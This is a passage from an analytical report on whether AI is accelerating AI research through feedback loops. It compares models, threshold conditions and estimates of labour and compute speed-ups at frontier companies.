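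In their model, better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better methods. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it, so one weak link can weaken the whole loop. Existing methods also make new ones easier or harder to find. With that effect included in the first term, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

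return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the company stops adding staff and chips. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. If it is below 1, growth slows once the other inputs stop growing.

In reality companies keep adding staff and chips, so a loop below 1 can also produce a large acceleration. Suppose methods have been tripling efficiency every year, and AI begins to help while people and experiment compute keep growing as before. Suppose also that a 1% rise in efficiency makes new discoveries come 0.5% faster in absolute terms. With training compute fixed, the equations in Cunningham and colleagues' model then give these results for a loop just below the threshold and one just above it:

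| Time since AI began to help | Pace of methods, loop strength 0.9 | Pace of methods, loop strength 1.1 | Gap on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6x | 1.9x | 0.7 points |
| 2 years | 2.5x | 3.8x | 5 points |
| 4 years | 5x | 45x | over 100 points |

With the weaker loop, the pace of progress eventually levels off at 10 times the old pace. With the stronger one, it becomes infinite after about 4.4 years. After one year, the two differ by less than the ordinary scatter of record-setting models, because growth in people and compute is still driving much of the progress in both. They diverge only after the stronger loop's small surplus and the weaker loop's small shortfall have had time to compound.

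Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate the strength of the real feedback loop. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. The acceleration is then self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

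The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening, since recent models have added far more to research than early ones.

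The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate they cite puts efficiency growth at 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If effort still tripled, the return to research would more than double and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which a gain of 9% would exceed. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. Redwood Research's figure of 1.55x would mean a gain of less than 3% per point, well below either threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

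A loop might also stay above the threshold only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of research until another part becomes the bottleneck. If a company's chip software runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double the software's speed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

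Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar condition and adds the delay between improving a model and benefiting from it in research:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small lead over the expected path grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

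Near the threshold of R = 1, a lead grows or shrinks slowly. Suppose growing difficulty would by itself erode a lead at a rate of 50% a year, and an improved model takes six months to affect research. Burtsev's equations then imply that a small lead grows by about 4% a year when R is 1.1 and shrinks by about 4% a year when R is 0.9. No test on two years of frontier releases could distinguish these two cases.

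The condition is testable in principle, but not with benchmark scores. The underlying speed of research cancels out of R, so a fast-moving company can be below the threshold and a slow one above it. To test the condition, a company would have to measure a, χ and σ over several development cycles. Even those measurements might not be enough, because companies learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, the industry as a whole can be above the threshold when every company in it is below.

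### What a doubling implies about research labour

Cotra calculates that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more. Training compute supplies part of that progress and its growth has not sped up, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. With labour and experiment compute weighted equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 times to allow for the easy ideas already used up.

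The answer depends heavily on two numbers that benchmark scores cannot supply. If better methods account for a share m of normal progress, and labour has an exponent of β in the discovery of methods, the labour needed for a doubling is:

labour = ((1 + m)/m)^(1/β)

| Share of progress from methods (m) | Labour exponent (β) | Labour needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.7 | 3.7x |
| 67% | 0.55 | 5.3x |
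| 67% | 0.3 | 21x |
| 55% | 0.5 | 8x |
| 18% | 0.5 | 42x |

The first three rows use Redwood Research's share and the range of exponents it considers plausible. The last two use Ho and colleagues' central and lowest estimates of the contribution from better methods. According to Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about 8x. Anthropic wrote in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported, or about 40x. Redwood Research doubts this, but Ho and colleagues' lowest estimate also gives a figure near 40x.

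The trend would have the same slope in every row. Benchmark data can help check the premise that the overall pace doubled, but not how much extra labour produced the doubling, or whether labour and experiment compute can replace each other as smoothly as the formula assumes. If researchers were already waiting for experiments to finish, even 40 times the labour might not double the pace.

Kwa (2026) estimates the extra labour without using benchmarks. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, they are √8, or about 2.8, times as productive in Kwa's simplest model. The estimate depends little on how well coding can replace other work, but more on whether AI writes longer code for the same job. Kwa lowers the estimate to 1.8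 to 2.1 times after applying a rough correction from METR's trial of early-2025 tools and allowing for AI helping less with important code.

In Redwood Research's formula, these gains of 1.8 to 2.8 times correspond to an overall pace of about 1.3x to 1.5x, which is at or above the top of the weak-feedback range but short of a doubling. Kwa suggests that a gain of about 3.5 times would be enough for a 2x speed-up in research and development alone. Redwood Research's figure of 5.3 times is higher because overall progress also depends on training compute, which would not have sped up.

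Kwa's estimate could be too low because it counts only help with code. It could also be too high if researchers now produce a lot of code they would never have considered worth writing by hand. It is still useful evidence because its errors are unrelated to benchmark saturation or release timing.

### The same slope from different causes

The verdicts so far concern only the pace of progress. The record says that the pace rose in 2024 and leaves open whether it has risen moderately since. It does not say why, because several combinations of inputs would produce the same slope. Redwood Research's formula gives four ways to double the overall pace:

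| What increases | AI or human labour | Experiment compute | Growth rate of training compute | Share of the acceleration due to added labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 5.3x | 1x | 1x | 100% |
| Labour and experiment compute | 2.5x | 2.5x | 1x | 44% |
| Experiment compute only | 1x | 7.7x | 1x | 0% |
| Training compute only | 1x | 1x | 4x | 0% |

The last row is implausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grow about 4-fold a year, and four times that exponential rate would be 256-fold a year. METR also found no faster growth in training compute at Anthropic.

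The second row is harder to dismiss. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. On that assumption, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. METR's finding does not cover experiment compute, so Anthropic's figures for it from before and after October 2025 would largely settle the matter.

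Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI indirectly caused the purchase. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help train better models. That loop can accelerate progress even if AI contributes nothing to research, so it would not count as feedback-driven acceleration in the sense used here. However, it would look the same on a benchmark chart.

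Cunningham and colleagues list the data that companies could publish to separate these causes. The most important are how quickly their methods are becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, which is the most direct measure of how much AI labour a company is buying.
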